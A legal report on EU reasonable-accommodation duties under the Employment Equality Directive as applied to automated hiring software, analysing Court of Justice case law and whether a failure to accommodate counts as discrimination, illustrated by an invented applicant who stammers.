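# Reasonable accommodation in automated hiring under EU equality law, and when a failure to accommodate is prima facie discrimination

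## The duty to accommodate, the forms of discrimination and automated hiring

Reasonable accommodation is a change an employer makes because a particular person with a disability needs it to get a job, do it or advance in it. A blind clerk may need screen-reading software, and a worker with a chronic illness may need shorter hours. In the European Union, the duty to accommodate comes from the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000), usually called the Employment Equality Directive (here "the Directive"). It bans discrimination at work on grounds of religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but it requires employers to accommodate only disability.

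The duty to accommodate could matter to many people. In 2024, 23.9% of people in the EU aged 16 and over reported that health problems had long limited their usual activities, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *Understanding EU policies for people with disabilities* (2021, last updated November 2026). Not all of them have a disability in the legal sense.

The Council addressed the Directive to the Member States, which had until 2 December 2003 to put it into national law and could take up to three more years for the rules on age and disability. They may give applicants more protection than the Directive does, but not less. An applicant who believes they were discriminated against therefore normally sues under national law. If the meaning of the Directive is in doubt, the national court can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (the Court of Justice) to interpret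 it. The interpretation binds the national court that asked and any other national court that faces a similar issue, but the court that asked still decides the dispute.

### Automated hiring and a running example

An automated hiring system is software that screens, tests, scores or ranks applicants, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Employers often buy it from a supplier, the company that makes or runs it. Some employers use several systems in sequence, so an applicant who fails one stage never reaches the next.

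Automated hiring commonly starts with CV screening. Software extracts qualifications, job titles and dates, and ranks the applicant against the job description. If it marks down gaps in employment, an applicant who spent two years in hospital will score lower.

Applicants who get through may then have to take a timed online test of reasoning, memory or reaction speed, sometimes built as a game. A blind applicant using a screen reader needs longer to hear a question than other people need to read it, but the time limit is the same for everyone.

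In a recorded interview, the applicant answers on-screen questions on camera, with no interviewer present. The software transcribes the answers and scores the transcript, and some systems also score features of the voice, such as pace and pauses. Speech recognition that works well for fluent speakers can garble the answers of someone who stammers.

In a chatbot interview, software asks questions by text or voice and chooses the next one based on the last answer. If the chatbot only speaks and the employer has provided no captions, a deaf applicant cannot take part.

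An employer could remove many of these barriers before anyone applies, for example by captioning the chatbot or dropping the time limit. Lawyers call this accessibility, meaning design that works for disabled people in general. Reasonable accommodation addresses a particular obstacle facing a particular person. Letting every applicant choose between a video and a written answer makes an interview more accessible, while switching one applicant to a written answer because of their disability accommodates that person.

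The example used from here on is invented. An applicant with a stammer applies to a large company for a job in its accounts department. The company sends all applicants to a recorded interview run by a supplier, with five questions and ninety seconds for each answer. The applicant looks for a way to ask for another format, such as written answers or a call with a person, but finds no box to tick or address to write to. The applicant records the answers anyway and stammers through most of them. The software scores the recording below the company's cut-off and sends a rejection the same evening. Nobody at the company has watched the recording or knows that the applicant stammers.

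The applicant in this case had no means of requesting an accommodation, so nobody refused one. This makes the case harder than the usual dispute, in which a worker asks for an accommodation and a manager refuses.

### What an employer must do when recruiting

The Directive neither mentions nor exempts software. Its scope depends on what the employer is doing. Under Article 3(1)(a), it applies in both the private and public sectors to conditions for access to employment, "including selection criteria and recruitment conditions". The company's cut-off score is a selection criterion, and its compulsory recorded interview is a recruitment condition.

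The duty to accommodate comes from Article 5, which requires employers to take "appropriate measures", where a particular case calls for them, so that a person with a disability can gain access to a job, take part and progress in it, or receive training. Because the duty covers access, it applies to people who do not yet have the job. In *HR Rail*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) applied Article 5 to a staff member who was still completing the training that formed part of his recruitment.

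Article 5 places the duty on employers, not suppliers, so a company that buys automated interviews from a supplier still owes the accommodation. The duty arises where accommodation is needed "in a particular case". The text does not require the person to have asked for it first, although the company in the example would certainly dispute that an employer can owe a measure nobody has requested.

Article 5 also exempts employers from measures that would impose a disproportionate burden on them. A burden is not disproportionate when the Member State's disability policy sufficiently remedies it, for instance through a grant.

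Three recitals fill this in. (A recital is one of the numbered statements of reasons at the head of an EU act; courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no duty of its own.)

Under Recital 17, no employer has to recruit a person who lacks the competence, capacity or availability for the "essential functions" of the post, meaning its core tasks, but this does not affect the duty to accommodate. The employer must therefore judge what a person could do with the accommodation in place. For the applicant in the example, the relevant ability is keeping accounts, with any adjustment the work calls for. Speaking fluently to a camera for ninety seconds is part of the selection procedure, and would be part of the job only if the post really involved something similar.

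Recital 20 describes "appropriate measures" as effective and practical measures that adapt the workplace to the disability, and gives as examples premises and equipment, patterns of working time, the distribution of tasks, and training or integration resources. These examples suit people already in work better than job applicants, and the same is largely true of the measures the Court of Justice has recognised so far. Waddington's *Reflections on the CJEU case law on reasonable accommodation* lists shorter hours, reassigned tasks, a new position, a transfer to another location, assistive devices and personal assistance, but not a different interview or test format. An employer would have only a weak argument that the duty therefore excludes changes to hiring procedures, because the recital's list is illustrative and Article 5 would do little for "access" if it did not cover those procedures.

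Recital 21 gives the factors for deciding whether a burden is disproportionate: the financial and other costs, the organisation's size and financial resources, and the possibility of public funding or other help. The answer depends on the particular employer, so the same change to an interview might be too much for a firm of six people but trivial for a company with thousands of staff.

### Who counts as a person with a disability

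The Council left "disability" undefined in the Directive, so the Court of Justice had to define it. *Twenty-five Years of Protection Against Disability-based Discrimination in the EU* (Spinoy, Waddington and Jacobs, 2025) traces how the Court's definition changed. In *Chacón Navas* (2006), the Court described disability as a lasting limitation that results from an impairment and hinders participation in professional life. This definition placed the cause of the hindrance in the person, and many critics called it a medical model.

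The Court revised the definition after the EU became a party to the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (the CRPD), under which disability arises from the way impairments and barriers interact. It did so in a Danish case about two employees whose employers had dismissed them after long absences through illness. The case is usually cited as *HK Danmark* and is summarised in the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on *Ring and Skouboe Werge* (2013). Disability now means a limitation resulting from a long-term physical, mental or psychological impairment that, in interaction with various barriers, may hinder a person from taking a full part in professional life on equal terms with other workers.

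In *Nobel Plastiques Iberica* (2019), a case about a Spanish factory worker with an elbow condition, the Court of Justice of the European Union restated its definition of disability and collected its later refinements. It does not matter whether the impairment results from birth, accident or illness. The impairment must hinder the person's work but need not make it impossible. Courts judge whether the limitation is long-term as of the date of the alleged discrimination, and one sign that it is long-term is the lack of a clear prognosis of short-term progress at that date. Courts decide whether the person has a disability before considering which accommodation would be suitable.

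The reference to barriers makes the definition depend on context. The trainee in *HR Rail* had a pacemaker, which would not have hindered him in most jobs. Waddington (2025), in *What Have We Learnt from the CJEU’s Case Law on Disability Discrimination*, explains that pacemakers react to the electromagnetic fields that railway tracks give off, which kept him from the work the railway had recruited him to do. A similar argument could be made about a stammer, which may matter little in a job done mostly in writing but a great deal when software scores speech. A stammer is usually long-term in adults, and an interview format that screens out people who stammer hinders their access to work. A company might reply that one interview at one firm is not "professional life", but that reply becomes weaker as more employers use the same kind of interview. A national court would have to decide the point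 on the evidence about the particular applicant.

The Court of Justice has never required an applicant to have an official certificate of disability, and Waddington finds no indication in its case law or in the Directive that protection depends on an official assessment. National practice is less generous. In *Exploring the Definition of Disability and the Reasonable Accommodation Duty*, Waddington and Broderick (2024) surveyed courts and equality bodies in all 27 Member States. They name Bulgaria, Greece and Ireland as states that require medical certification and Denmark, Italy and Slovakia as states that rely on documentation, and they consider a requirement of formal assessment incompatible with the Court's case law. Official status is not sufficient for protection either. In *Nobel Plastiques*, the Court held that belonging to a protected category under Spanish health and safety law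 did not by itself make a worker disabled within the meaning of the Directive.

In *Bervidi* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an employer must also accommodate an employee who is not disabled herself but cares for her disabled child.

### Two definitions of discrimination

Article 2 of the Directive defines the "principle of equal treatment" as the absence of direct or indirect discrimination on any of the protected grounds. Direct discrimination is treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a ground such as disability. For example, an employer that discards every application mentioning epilepsy discriminates directly.

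Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people with a particular disability at a particular disadvantage compared with others. The Danish dispute concerned a law that let employers dismiss staff at one month's notice after 120 days of paid sick leave within twelve months. The Court of Justice found no direct discrimination, because the rule applied to disabled and non-disabled workers alike. But the rule was liable to discriminate indirectly, because disabled workers face the risk of illness connected with their disability on top of the ordinary risk of falling ill, and so are more likely to reach 120 days.

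A disadvantage of this kind is not always unlawful, because Article 2(2)(b) contains two exceptions. Under point (i), the employer can show that the rule serves a legitimate aim by means that are appropriate and necessary. Point (ii) applies only to disability and covers cases where national law obliges the employer to take measures in line with Article 5. In *Nobel Plastiques*, the Court of Justice made the outcome depend on whether the employer had actually provided the accommodation, although point (ii), read literally, excludes indirect discrimination even if the employer ignores the obligation.

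Article 2 of the Directive also treats harassment and an instruction to discriminate as discrimination, but it does not list refusal of reasonable accommodation.

Article 2 of the CRPD, which the Court set out in both *Nobel Plastiques* and *Bervidi*, defines discrimination on the basis of disability as any distinction, exclusion or restriction on that basis whose purpose or effect is to impair the equal enjoyment of human rights. It includes "all forms of discrimination, including denial of reasonable accommodation". The CRPD defines reasonable accommodation much as the Directive does, as necessary and appropriate adjustments, where a particular case needs them, that do not impose a disproportionate or undue burden. The two instruments therefore largely agree on what an employer must do, but only the CRPD expressly lists a failure to do it as a form of discrimination.

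The difference arose because the Council adopted the Directive in 2000, six years before the United Nations concluded the CRPD. The EU approved the convention in 2009, and its provisions are now part of EU law. The Court of Justice repeated in 2025 that courts must interpret the Directive consistently with the convention "as far as possible". That qualification leaves room for disagreement. On the separate-form view, the CRPD definition applies to the Directive, so a refusal to accommodate is itself a form of discrimination. On the two-forms view, the list in Article 2 of the Directive is closed, and a refusal is discrimination only when it meets the test for direct or indirect discrimination.

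Both sides can cite Article 5. It requires employers to accommodate "in order to guarantee compliance with the principle of equal treatment", which ties the duty firmly to equality and so supports the separate-form view. But the Directive defines that principle as the absence of direct and indirect discrimination, which supports the two-forms view.

If the separate-form view is right, the case of the applicant with the stammer concerns only that applicant, the interview and the missing alternative. If the two-forms view is right, the applicant will probably have to identify a neutral practice and show that it disadvantages people who stammer as a group. That is difficult for someone who has seen only the system's five questions and a rejection.

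### Three meanings of "prima facie discrimination"

"Prima facie" is Latin for "at first sight", and in discussions of accommodation the phrase can carry three different meanings.

One meaning of prima facie discrimination comes from the law of evidence. Under Article 10 of the Directive, people who consider themselves wronged must establish facts from which a court may presume direct or indirect discrimination. The respondent, here the employer, must then prove that there was no breach of the principle of equal treatment. The Latin phrase appears in recital 31 rather than in the article. The recital says that the burden of proof must shift when there is a "prima facie case of discrimination". It adds that the employer does not have to prove that the claimant has a particular disability, so the applicant must be ready to show the stammer. Under recital 15, national courts and other national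 bodies assess such facts, and national rules may allow a claimant to establish indirect discrimination by any means, including statistics. Member States may adopt rules of evidence that favour claimants more. They need not apply the shift where the court itself investigates the facts, and it does not apply in criminal proceedings.

Lawyers also call a disadvantage prima facie discriminatory when it may still be justified. Suppose everyone in the example agrees that the interview scores speech and that people who stammer do worse in it. The interview is then prima facie indirectly discriminatory, and the remaining dispute is whether the company has a legitimate aim and whether scoring speech is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue it.

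Finally, "prima facie discrimination" can mean a breach that is discrimination unless the employer has an excuse. Someone who holds the separate-form view might say that failing to offer the applicant another format is prima facie discrimination, meaning it is unlawful unless the change would have been a disproportionate burden.

Confusing these meanings can hide a gap in an argument. A lawyer may persuade a court that a failure to accommodate is unlawful unless excused and still lose, because the client could not establish enough facts for the court to presume that the failure happened. From here on, this report uses "prima facie discrimination" only in its evidential sense, meaning facts from which a court may presume discrimination, so that the employer must prove there was none. The applicant in the example can prove the stammer, the format of the interview, the missing contact address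 and the speed of the rejection. Only the company and its supplier may know how the software arrived at the score, and even they may not.

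## The view that refusing accommodation is discrimination in itself

Supporters of the separate-form view argue that the EU changed what the Directive means by joining the CRPD, and that the Court of Justice has since decided cases as if a refusal were enough by itself to be discrimination. They don't claim that the Council wrote this into the Directive in 2000. On their view, the applicant with the stammer has to show that they have a disability, that a change (written answers, say) would have removed the barrier, and that the company failed to make it. The company can then defend itself by showing that the change would have been a disproportionate burden.

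### Reading the Directive in line with the CRPD

An international agreement that the EU concludes binds the EU institutions and the Member States. It ranks below the EU Treaties but above directives, so the Court of Justice reads directives in line with such agreements as far as it can. The Court noted in *Nobel Plastiques* that the appendix to the Council's decision approving the CRPD lists the Directive, which covers employment, among the EU acts dealing with matters the convention governs.

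The rule applies only where the Directive's wording allows more than one reading, in which case a court must choose the reading that fits the CRPD. The Court of Justice has already revised its definition of disability in this way, and gave the EU's approval of the convention as the reason. Supporters of the separate-form view argue that "discrimination" should be treated the same way.

An obvious objection to this view is that the Council left "disability" undefined, so the Court had to define it, whereas Article 2 of the Directive does define discrimination. The argument therefore depends heavily on how the Court has interpreted Article 5 since the EU joined the CRPD, and three judgments matter most.

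### *HR Rail*: a case decided on Article 5 alone

HR Rail, the sole employer of railway staff in Belgium, hired the trainee in 2016 to maintain tracks. After he received his pacemaker, the company's medical centre declared him permanently unfit for that work but fit for moderate activity away from magnetic fields, heights and vibration. The company moved him to a warehouse job and in July 2018 promised him personal support in finding a new post. Two months later it dismissed him and barred him from being rehired at his old grade for five years. It explained that permanent staff who could no longer do their jobs had a right to reassignment, but trainees did not.

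In *HR Rail* (2022), the Belgian Council of State asked the Court of Justice only whether Article 5 obliges an employer to move a person who can no longer do his job because of a disability to another post that he is able to do. The Court reasoned directly from the duty to accommodate. The Directive covers trainees, and nobody disputed the disability. Article 5 requires effective and practical measures that take "each individual situation into account". The Court then recalled that the CRPD counts denial of reasonable accommodation as discrimination, and held that a move to another post can be an appropriate measure. An employer must therefore offer one if it has a vacancy that the person has the competence, capability and availability to fill, unless this would be a disproportionate burden. The Court added that the trainee's time in the warehouse might be relevant when the Belgian court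 assessed the burden.

In *HR Rail*, the Court did not ask whether the employer had treated the trainee less favourably than someone in a comparable situation. It also did not look for a neutral rule that put a group at a disadvantage, or for a legitimate aim behind such a rule. *Tartu Vangla* (2021), decided seven months earlier, concerned an Estonian prison officer whose hearing fell below a legal minimum. There the Court first found a difference of treatment based on disability, and considered accommodation only when it asked whether that difference was justified. Supporters of the separate-form view see *HR Rail* as in effect applying an independent test for refusals, though the Court did not call it that.

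That reading is plausible, but the circumstances of the case weaken it. The Belgian court had asked only about Article 5. Belgian law already lists refusal of reasonable accommodation as a form of discrimination, so the Belgian court did not need the Court of Justice to decide whether it was one. *HR Rail* shows that a court can decide a case under Article 5 without relying on Article 2, but it left open whether a breach of Article 5 also counts as discrimination under the Directive.

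### *Ca Na Negreta*: an automatic dismissal

The next case came from the High Court of Justice of the Balearic Islands. A man who drove a waste collection lorry full time broke his heel in an accident at work. At his request, his employer moved him to the mobile collection points, where he drove less and the work suited his physical limits. The employer later ended his contract because he was permanently unable to do his normal occupation. According to Mondaq's *News on employment contract termination and permanent disability in Spain*, the dismissal was based on Article 49(1)(e) of the Spanish Workers' Statute, which allowed a contract to end on grounds that included total permanent incapacity.

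In *Ca Na Negreta* (2024), the Court of Justice held that Article 5 of the Directive rules out a national law that lets employers dismiss a worker who has become permanently unable to do their job because of a disability, without first making or maintaining reasonable accommodation or showing that it would be a disproportionate burden. *Reasonable accommodation for persons with disabilities* (2025), a joint factsheet by the European Court of Human Rights and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, summarises the reasoning. The Court read the Directive consistently with the CRPD and concluded that discrimination includes denial of reasonable accommodation. Subject to checks by the Spanish court, it found that the Spanish law appeared to free employers from the duty to accommodate even a worker who could do another job, and did not appear to make them demonstrate a disproportionate burden.

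This judgment adds two things to *HR Rail*. The Court used the CRPD definition as a premise about discrimination and then found a law incompatible with Article 5. It also treated the lack of proof of a disproportionate burden as a defect, which implies that the employer must prove that burden. The resulting structure is close to the one the separate-form view proposes, in which the employer breaches the duty unless it establishes an excuse.

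The facts can also be compared with automated hiring. Under the Spanish law, official recognition of incapacity could lead to dismissal without the employer having to consider an adjustment. In the running example, a low score on the recorded interview leads to rejection in the same way. A lawyer for the applicant could argue that if Spain could not leave this step out of its legislation, an employer may not leave it out of a hiring procedure. The argument is reasonable but untested. The Court was reviewing a statute, and the lorry driver's employer knew about his injury because he had asked for a different post. The Court also based its conclusion on Article 5, although it mentioned discrimination in its reasoning.

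### *Bervidi*: the CRPD overrides the wording of Article 5

G.L. supervised an underground station in Italy for a company the judgment calls AB. Her son needed a care programme at a fixed time each afternoon, so she repeatedly asked for a permanent post with fixed hours, even at a lower grade. AB gave her a fixed workplace and better shifts than her colleagues, but only provisionally. She sued in Rome in 2019 for a permanent morning shift from 08:30 to 15:00, a plan to end the discrimination, and compensation. She lost at first instance and on appeal, where the court held that AB had in any case accommodated her, if only provisionally. AB dismissed her in 2022 while the litigation continued. Italy's Supreme Court of Cassation then asked the Court of Justice whether the ban on indirect discrimination protected her as a carer, and whether AB owed her reasonable accommodation.

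Both the wording of Article 5 and precedent were against her. Article 5 requires measures "to enable a person with a disability" to work, and she did not have a disability. In *Coleman* (2008), which concerned direct discrimination against another mother of a disabled child, the Court had named Article 5 among the provisions that apply only to disabled people.

In *Bervidi*, the Court of Justice reached the opposite result. It first held that the ban on indirect discrimination extends to a parent who cares for a disabled child, citing, among other provisions, the CRPD's definition of discrimination and stressing the words "any" and "all forms". It explained that it had not been asked about the scope of Article 5 in *Coleman*, and that in 2008 the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights was not yet in force and the EU had not yet approved the CRPD. It quoted the CRPD definition again and held that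 accommodation under the convention is not limited to disabled people's needs at work. The CRPD also protects disabled children, who need their parents' help. The Court added that without a duty to accommodate the parent, the ban on indirect discrimination against her would lose much of its effect.

The judgment supports the separate-form view in two ways. First, the Court gave the CRPD enough weight to extend Article 5 beyond its wording, to someone without a disability, which makes it harder to insist that Article 2 must be confined to its own wording. Second, the Court's approach to the claim resembles an independent test. It described the alleged discrimination as arising from the failure to adapt G.L.'s working hours. On accommodation, it left the Italian court to assess only whether permanent fixed hours would be a disproportionate burden. It did not ask for a comparison between carers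 of disabled children and other staff.

Waddington calls the judgment "highly teleological" because the Court reasoned from the purpose of the law more than from its words. She notes that the Court never explicitly engaged with the definition of indirect discrimination, which refers to persons "having" a particular disability. She also objects that accommodating carers does not serve Article 5's stated purpose of helping disabled people get into work and advance. Her criticism is fair, but supporters of the separate-form view can also use it as evidence. If the Court had been applying the test for indirect discrimination, it should have identified the neutral rule and whom it disadvantaged.

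The ruling in *Bervidi* poses a difficulty for this view because the Court held that the employer must accommodate the parent in order to ensure compliance with equal treatment "and the prohibition of indirect discrimination". The Court had just twice quoted the CRPD's definition of discrimination, which includes denial of reasonable accommodation, and could easily have given G.L. a claim on that basis, but it tied the duty to indirect discrimination instead. The Italian court had framed its questions in those terms, which partly explains the choice, but *Bervidi* is still much better evidence of the CRPD's influence than of a new form of discrimination.

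### The 2025 factsheet and its footnote

The joint factsheet goes further than any of these rulings. According to its introduction, both the Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights have considered that failing to take appropriate accommodation measures "amounts to discriminatory treatment". The European Court of Human Rights applies the European Convention on Human Rights and is not an EU court. An applicant's lawyer would want to quote the factsheet's sentence.

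For the Court of Justice, the footnote cites paragraph 62 of *Nobel Plastiques*. That paragraph only restates the test for indirect discrimination, including the exception for employers whom national law obliges to take appropriate measures. It does not say that failing to accommodate is discrimination. The Court came closer in paragraph 71, where it held that dismissing the worker under the company's selection criteria would be indirect discrimination if the company had not accommodated her, and then recalled the CRPD definition. Even there, the discrimination was a dismissal under criteria that put disabled workers at a disadvantage, which is also how the factsheet's own summary describes the case. The footnote therefore does not support such a general statement.

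The European Court of Human Rights and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights also state that the factsheet does not bind the Strasbourg court. They last updated it on 30 June 2025, ten weeks before *Bervidi*. It is evidence of how two official bodies read the case law, and a judge will probably give it no more weight than that.

The statement is better supported for the Strasbourg court, which found in *Çam v. Turkey* (2016) that a music academy had discriminated against a blind student by refusing to enrol her without considering how to accommodate her. In *Toplak and Mrak v. Slovenia* (2021), a case about two wheelchair users' access to polling stations, the court described reasonable accommodation as a way to correct unjustified inequalities that amount to discrimination, but it found no violation on the facts.

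These judgments offer another argument for the separate-form view, one that does not depend on the CRPD's definition. In *Bervidi*, the Court of Justice held that Article 21 of the Charter, which bans "any discrimination" on grounds including disability, guarantees at least as much as the ban on discrimination in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Directive puts Article 21 into practice in employment. On this argument, if refusing accommodation is discrimination under the Convention, it must be discrimination under the Charter and therefore under the Directive. The argument is incomplete because the Convention's ban applies only alongside another Convention right, such as the right to education, and the Strasbourg accommodation cases in the factsheet concerned schools, buildings and voting. Applying them to a job interview would need a further argument about which Convention right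 is at stake.

### What a claimant gains from a separate form

An applicant could often win under either view, but Lisa Waddington, the most prominent advocate of a separate form of discrimination, has argued that the classification has practical consequences. She expects it to raise awareness of the duty, mark a breach as serious, help claimants with proof, improve sanctions and remedies, and make national enforcement more effective.

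The gain in awareness is plausible, because an employer who reads Article 5 by itself may see a list of adjustments to consider for existing staff. Knowing that refusing an adjustment is discrimination gives the employer a reason to ask, before buying interview software, how candidates will request another format.

If refusing accommodation were a separate form of discrimination under the Directive, applicants would not have to compare groups to prove it, and so would not need other candidates' scores. There would also be a much stronger case for applying the shift in the burden of proof under Article 10.

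Treating a refusal to accommodate as discrimination matters particularly for the remedies open to unsuccessful job applicants. An employee whose employer fails to adapt the workplace may also have a claim under the employment contract or health and safety law. An applicant usually has neither, so a discrimination claim may be the only one available, and bodies that handle discrimination complaints may have no power over a breach that falls outside the definition of discrimination. The classification makes less difference to sanctions, because Article 17 of the Directive already requires effective, proportionate and dissuasive sanctions for breaches of any national provision that implements the Directive, including the rules on accommodation.

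These advantages carry some legal weight, because the Court of Justice often prefers the reading that makes a right effective. It reasoned this way in *Bervidi* when it extended the accommodation duty to carers. But the advantages do not prove that the law already contains a separate form of discrimination.

Treating a refusal to accommodate as a separate form of discrimination would also make disproportionate burden the employer's main defence. In her 2025 review of the Court's recent cases, Waddington observed that Advocates General, who advise the Court, had considered what counts as a disproportionate burden, but that this was still unclear. A claimant could therefore have a simpler test for discrimination and still find it hard to predict whether the employer's defence would succeed.

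### The view applied to automated hiring

*Tackling Algorithmic Disability Discrimination in the Hiring Process* (Buyl, Cociancig and colleagues, 2022) applies to hiring software the view that refusing accommodation is a separate form of discrimination. The paper was written by four lawyers and AI researchers, including a legal officer at Unia, the Belgian equality body. In their conference slides, they argue that the right to reasonable accommodation covers the whole hiring process, that violating this right is discrimination, and that a presumption of discrimination reverses the burden of proof.

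They cite Articles 3 and 5 of the Directive for the first step, and the text supports them. The duty to accommodate applies to a scored video as much as to a conversation with a manager.

The middle step is the disputed one, and the slides state it in one line, without an article number, case or argument. It is correct as a statement of Belgian law, but as a statement of EU law it needs the reasoning from the CRPD and the case law set out above. Someone who holds the two-forms view would reject this step.

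They cite Article 10 for the reversal of the burden of proof, again without argument. That article refers to direct or indirect discrimination, so whether it covers a refusal that is neither depends partly on the previous step.

Buyl and colleagues' account of disability supports the view that refusing accommodation is discrimination in itself more than their legal reasoning does. Disabled people vary widely. One applicant needs more time for a test, another avoids eye contact in an interview, and another has a gap in their CV after a long illness. Technical work on discrimination tends to treat other protected groups as uniform, which fits disability badly. An average score for "disabled applicants" could look acceptable even if the software rejected nearly everyone who stammers, and any one company may have too few applicants who stammer to produce a meaningful figure for them. A legal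 test based on what the individual applicant needed avoids the problem.

They also describe practical obstacles that a claimant should expect an employer to raise. Software cannot easily adjust its decisions to so many different conditions. Bringing in a person costs money and does not necessarily lead to a better decision. It is hard to say how much an employer should invest or how far a given limitation matters to the assessment. They suggest that the software should recommend accommodations to a human recruiter, which would at least put the question to someone who could act on it.

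Another problem in their slides is that applicants have to trust an employer before they disclose a disability. In *HR Rail*, *Ca Na Negreta* and *Bervidi*, the employer knew about the disability or the caring duties before it acted. In the running example, the company with the recorded interview did not know about the stammer, so it could say that it refused nothing. The applicant's best reply may be an analogy with *HK Danmark*, in which the Court held that an employer cannot count absences against a worker if its own failure to accommodate caused them. By the same logic, a company that offers no way to ask for an adjustment should not benefit from never having received a request. The Court has not gone that far in any of these cases.

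### Objections and replies

Opponents of the separate-form view point out that the CRPD has no direct effect, meaning that individuals cannot rely on its provisions in court as a source of rights. The Court of Justice held in *Z.* (2014), a case about an Irish teacher who became a mother through surrogacy and was refused paid leave, that the convention's provisions depend on further measures by the parties. This is true but does not settle the matter. The separate-form view uses the convention to interpret the Directive, and the Court did the same in *Bervidi*, more than ten years after *Z.*

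The lack of direct effect makes claims against private employers harder. An applicant cannot normally enforce the Directive against a private company, so the national court has to read its own legislation in line with the Directive, and the Directive in line with the CRPD. Each interpretation can go only as far as the wording permits. If a national statute expressly excludes refusals of accommodation from its definition of discrimination, interpretation may not be enough. The applicant might then rely on Article 21 of the Charter, as the Court allowed a job applicant to do against a private employer in *Egenberger* (2018). That case concerned religion, however, and the applicant would still have to persuade the court that refusing accommodation is discrimination under Article 21.

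The Court has never ruled that refusal is a separate form of discrimination, which is another objection to this view. Anyone who cites *HR Rail* or *Ca Na Negreta* for that ruling overstates them. But the Court answers the questions national courts send it, and none of the three national courts asked this one. National courts also have to read a ruling in the light of its reasoning, which in all three judgments includes the CRPD definition. However, the Court presents that definition as the convention's and has not yet expressly adopted it as the Directive's.

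The hardest objection to answer is textual. Article 2(1) defines equal treatment as the absence of direct or indirect discrimination. The duty to read the Directive consistently with the CRPD applies only "as far as possible", and the convention's own definition of discrimination applies "for the purposes of the present Convention". Supporters can reply that the two-part definition in Article 2(1) is less closed than it looks, because later paragraphs of the same article also treat harassment and instructions to discriminate as discrimination. In *Bervidi*, the Court of Justice also emphasised that Article 2(1) prohibits any "discrimination whatsoever" and that the Directive aims to combat all forms of discrimination on grounds of disability.

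However, the harassment example also supports the opposite view. The Council expressly made harassment a form of discrimination but did not do the same for a refusal of accommodation, and the EU legislature has not amended Article 2 since the EU joined the CRPD. Supporters therefore need the Court to interpret Article 2 as freely as it interpreted Article 5 in *Bervidi*, which is possible but far from certain. For now, the applicant with the stammer should plead indirect discrimination as well as the refusal itself, in case the national court treats the list in Article 2 as complete.

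## The view that a refusal counts only as direct or indirect discrimination

On the two-forms view, an employer that refuses an adjustment breaches Article 5 of the Directive but does not necessarily discriminate. Accommodation still matters, mainly because an employer that has made no adjustment loses one of its defences.

### Where the Directive mentions accommodation

The strongest support for this view is the wording of Article 2(1), which names only direct and indirect discrimination. Lawyers normally treat such a definition as complete. The Council had accommodation in mind when it wrote Article 2, because point (ii) of Article 2(2)(b) refers to Article 5, but it used that reference to give employers an exception to indirect discrimination. If it had wanted refusal to accommodate to be a form of discrimination, Article 2 was the obvious place to say so.

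The Court of Justice drew a similar line in *Chacón Navas* (2006), in which a Spanish catering company had dismissed an employee during a long sickness absence. The Court held that treating someone unfavourably because of a disability breaches the Directive only if the treatment meets the definition of discrimination in Article 2(1). It repeated this in *HK Danmark* and *Nobel Plastiques*, both decided after the EU had approved the CRPD. In both cases the Court used the convention to interpret the Directive, so the rule does not just reflect the law before the CRPD.

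It settles less than supporters would like, though, because the employees in all three cases were challenging their dismissal or its terms, and the Court did not have to decide what follows from a refusal alone. In *Chacón Navas* the Court considered accommodation as part of whether a dismissal is lawful, saying that an employer may not dismiss someone because of a disability if that person could perform the essential functions of the post with reasonable accommodation. Supporters of the two-forms view think the duty is meant to work this way.

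### An exception that seems to cancel the rule

Article 2(2)(b) contains two exceptions to indirect discrimination. Point (i), the justification exception, covers rules with a legitimate aim, and point (ii), the accommodation exception, covers employers that national law obliges to accommodate.

Whittle (2002), in *The Framework Directive for equal treatment in employment and occupation*, used the example of a driving licence to explain the purpose of the accommodation exception. An employer might ask for a licence for a job in which driving is useful but not essential, a requirement that blind applicants cannot meet. If the employer has to accommodate a blind applicant, for instance by swapping some tasks with a colleague or paying for taxis, it may keep the requirement for everyone else. Whittle thought that both sides gained from this, but it has a drawback for disabled people as a group,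 because the rule survives and the next blind applicant has to ask again. A successful claim of indirect discrimination would normally remove the rule.

The exception is oddly worded. Read literally, it excuses an employer merely for being under the duty to accommodate. Article 5 requires every Member State to impose that duty, so the ban on indirect disability discrimination would not apply to any employer in a state that had implemented Article 5. Only employers in states that had failed to implement it would have to justify their rules.

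Whittle noticed the problem but expected it to do little harm, because an employer that invoked the exception would have to admit that it had a duty to accommodate and had not performed it, which could only help the claimant. This assumes, as Whittle believed, that failing to accommodate is itself discrimination. On the two-forms view the admission would help much less, because the claimant would have proved a breach of Article 5 but lost the claim of indirect discrimination.

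Supporters of the two-forms view therefore need the Court of Justice's reading in *Nobel Plastiques*, under which the exception protects an employer only if it has already provided the accommodation. This is slightly awkward for them, because they defend the exact words of Article 2(1) while accepting a correction to the words of Article 2(2)(b)(ii), and an opponent can ask why a court may correct one but not the other. Their best answer is that the correction makes an existing exception workable, while a third form of discrimination would add something that the Council left out.

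### *HK Danmark*: one rule and two answers

In *HK Danmark*, the trade union of that name sued on behalf of two dismissed employees. Jette Ring worked for a housing association and had back pain that doctors could not treat. The association dismissed her in November 2005, then immediately advertised a 22-hour-a-week office job at its branch in the same area. Lone Skouboe Werge, a management secretary, had whiplash from a road accident, and the authorities later found that she could work about eight hours a week. Both employers relied on the Danish rule allowing one month's notice after 120 days of paid sick leave. The union argued that they should have offered shorter hours instead.

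The Danish court asked about absences with two different causes, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (2013) answered separately for each. If the employee was absent because the employer had failed to accommodate her, the Directive ruled out the short notice period. The Court reasoned that such absences result from that failure rather than from the disability. On this point, it did not compare groups or consider justification.

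If the employee was absent because of the disability itself, the Court applied Article 2. It found no direct discrimination, because days of sick leave are not inseparably linked to disability, but it did find a disadvantage for disabled workers that Denmark had to justify. The Danish government argued that the rule encouraged employers to hire and keep people who were likely to be ill often. The Court accepted that aim, stressing the wide discretion of Member States in employment policy, and left the Danish court to decide whether the rule went further than necessary. A company choosing interview software could not rely on the discretion given to Member States.

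Both sides can use this judgment, but it does not settle the dispute. The answer about the employer's own failing looks like an independent test for refusals, because the Court reached it without relying on Article 2. On the two-forms view, that answer concerns only what caused the absences, and the unlawful act is still the use of the 120-day rule against the employee. On either reading, an employer that caused the poor result by failing to accommodate cannot rely on that result.

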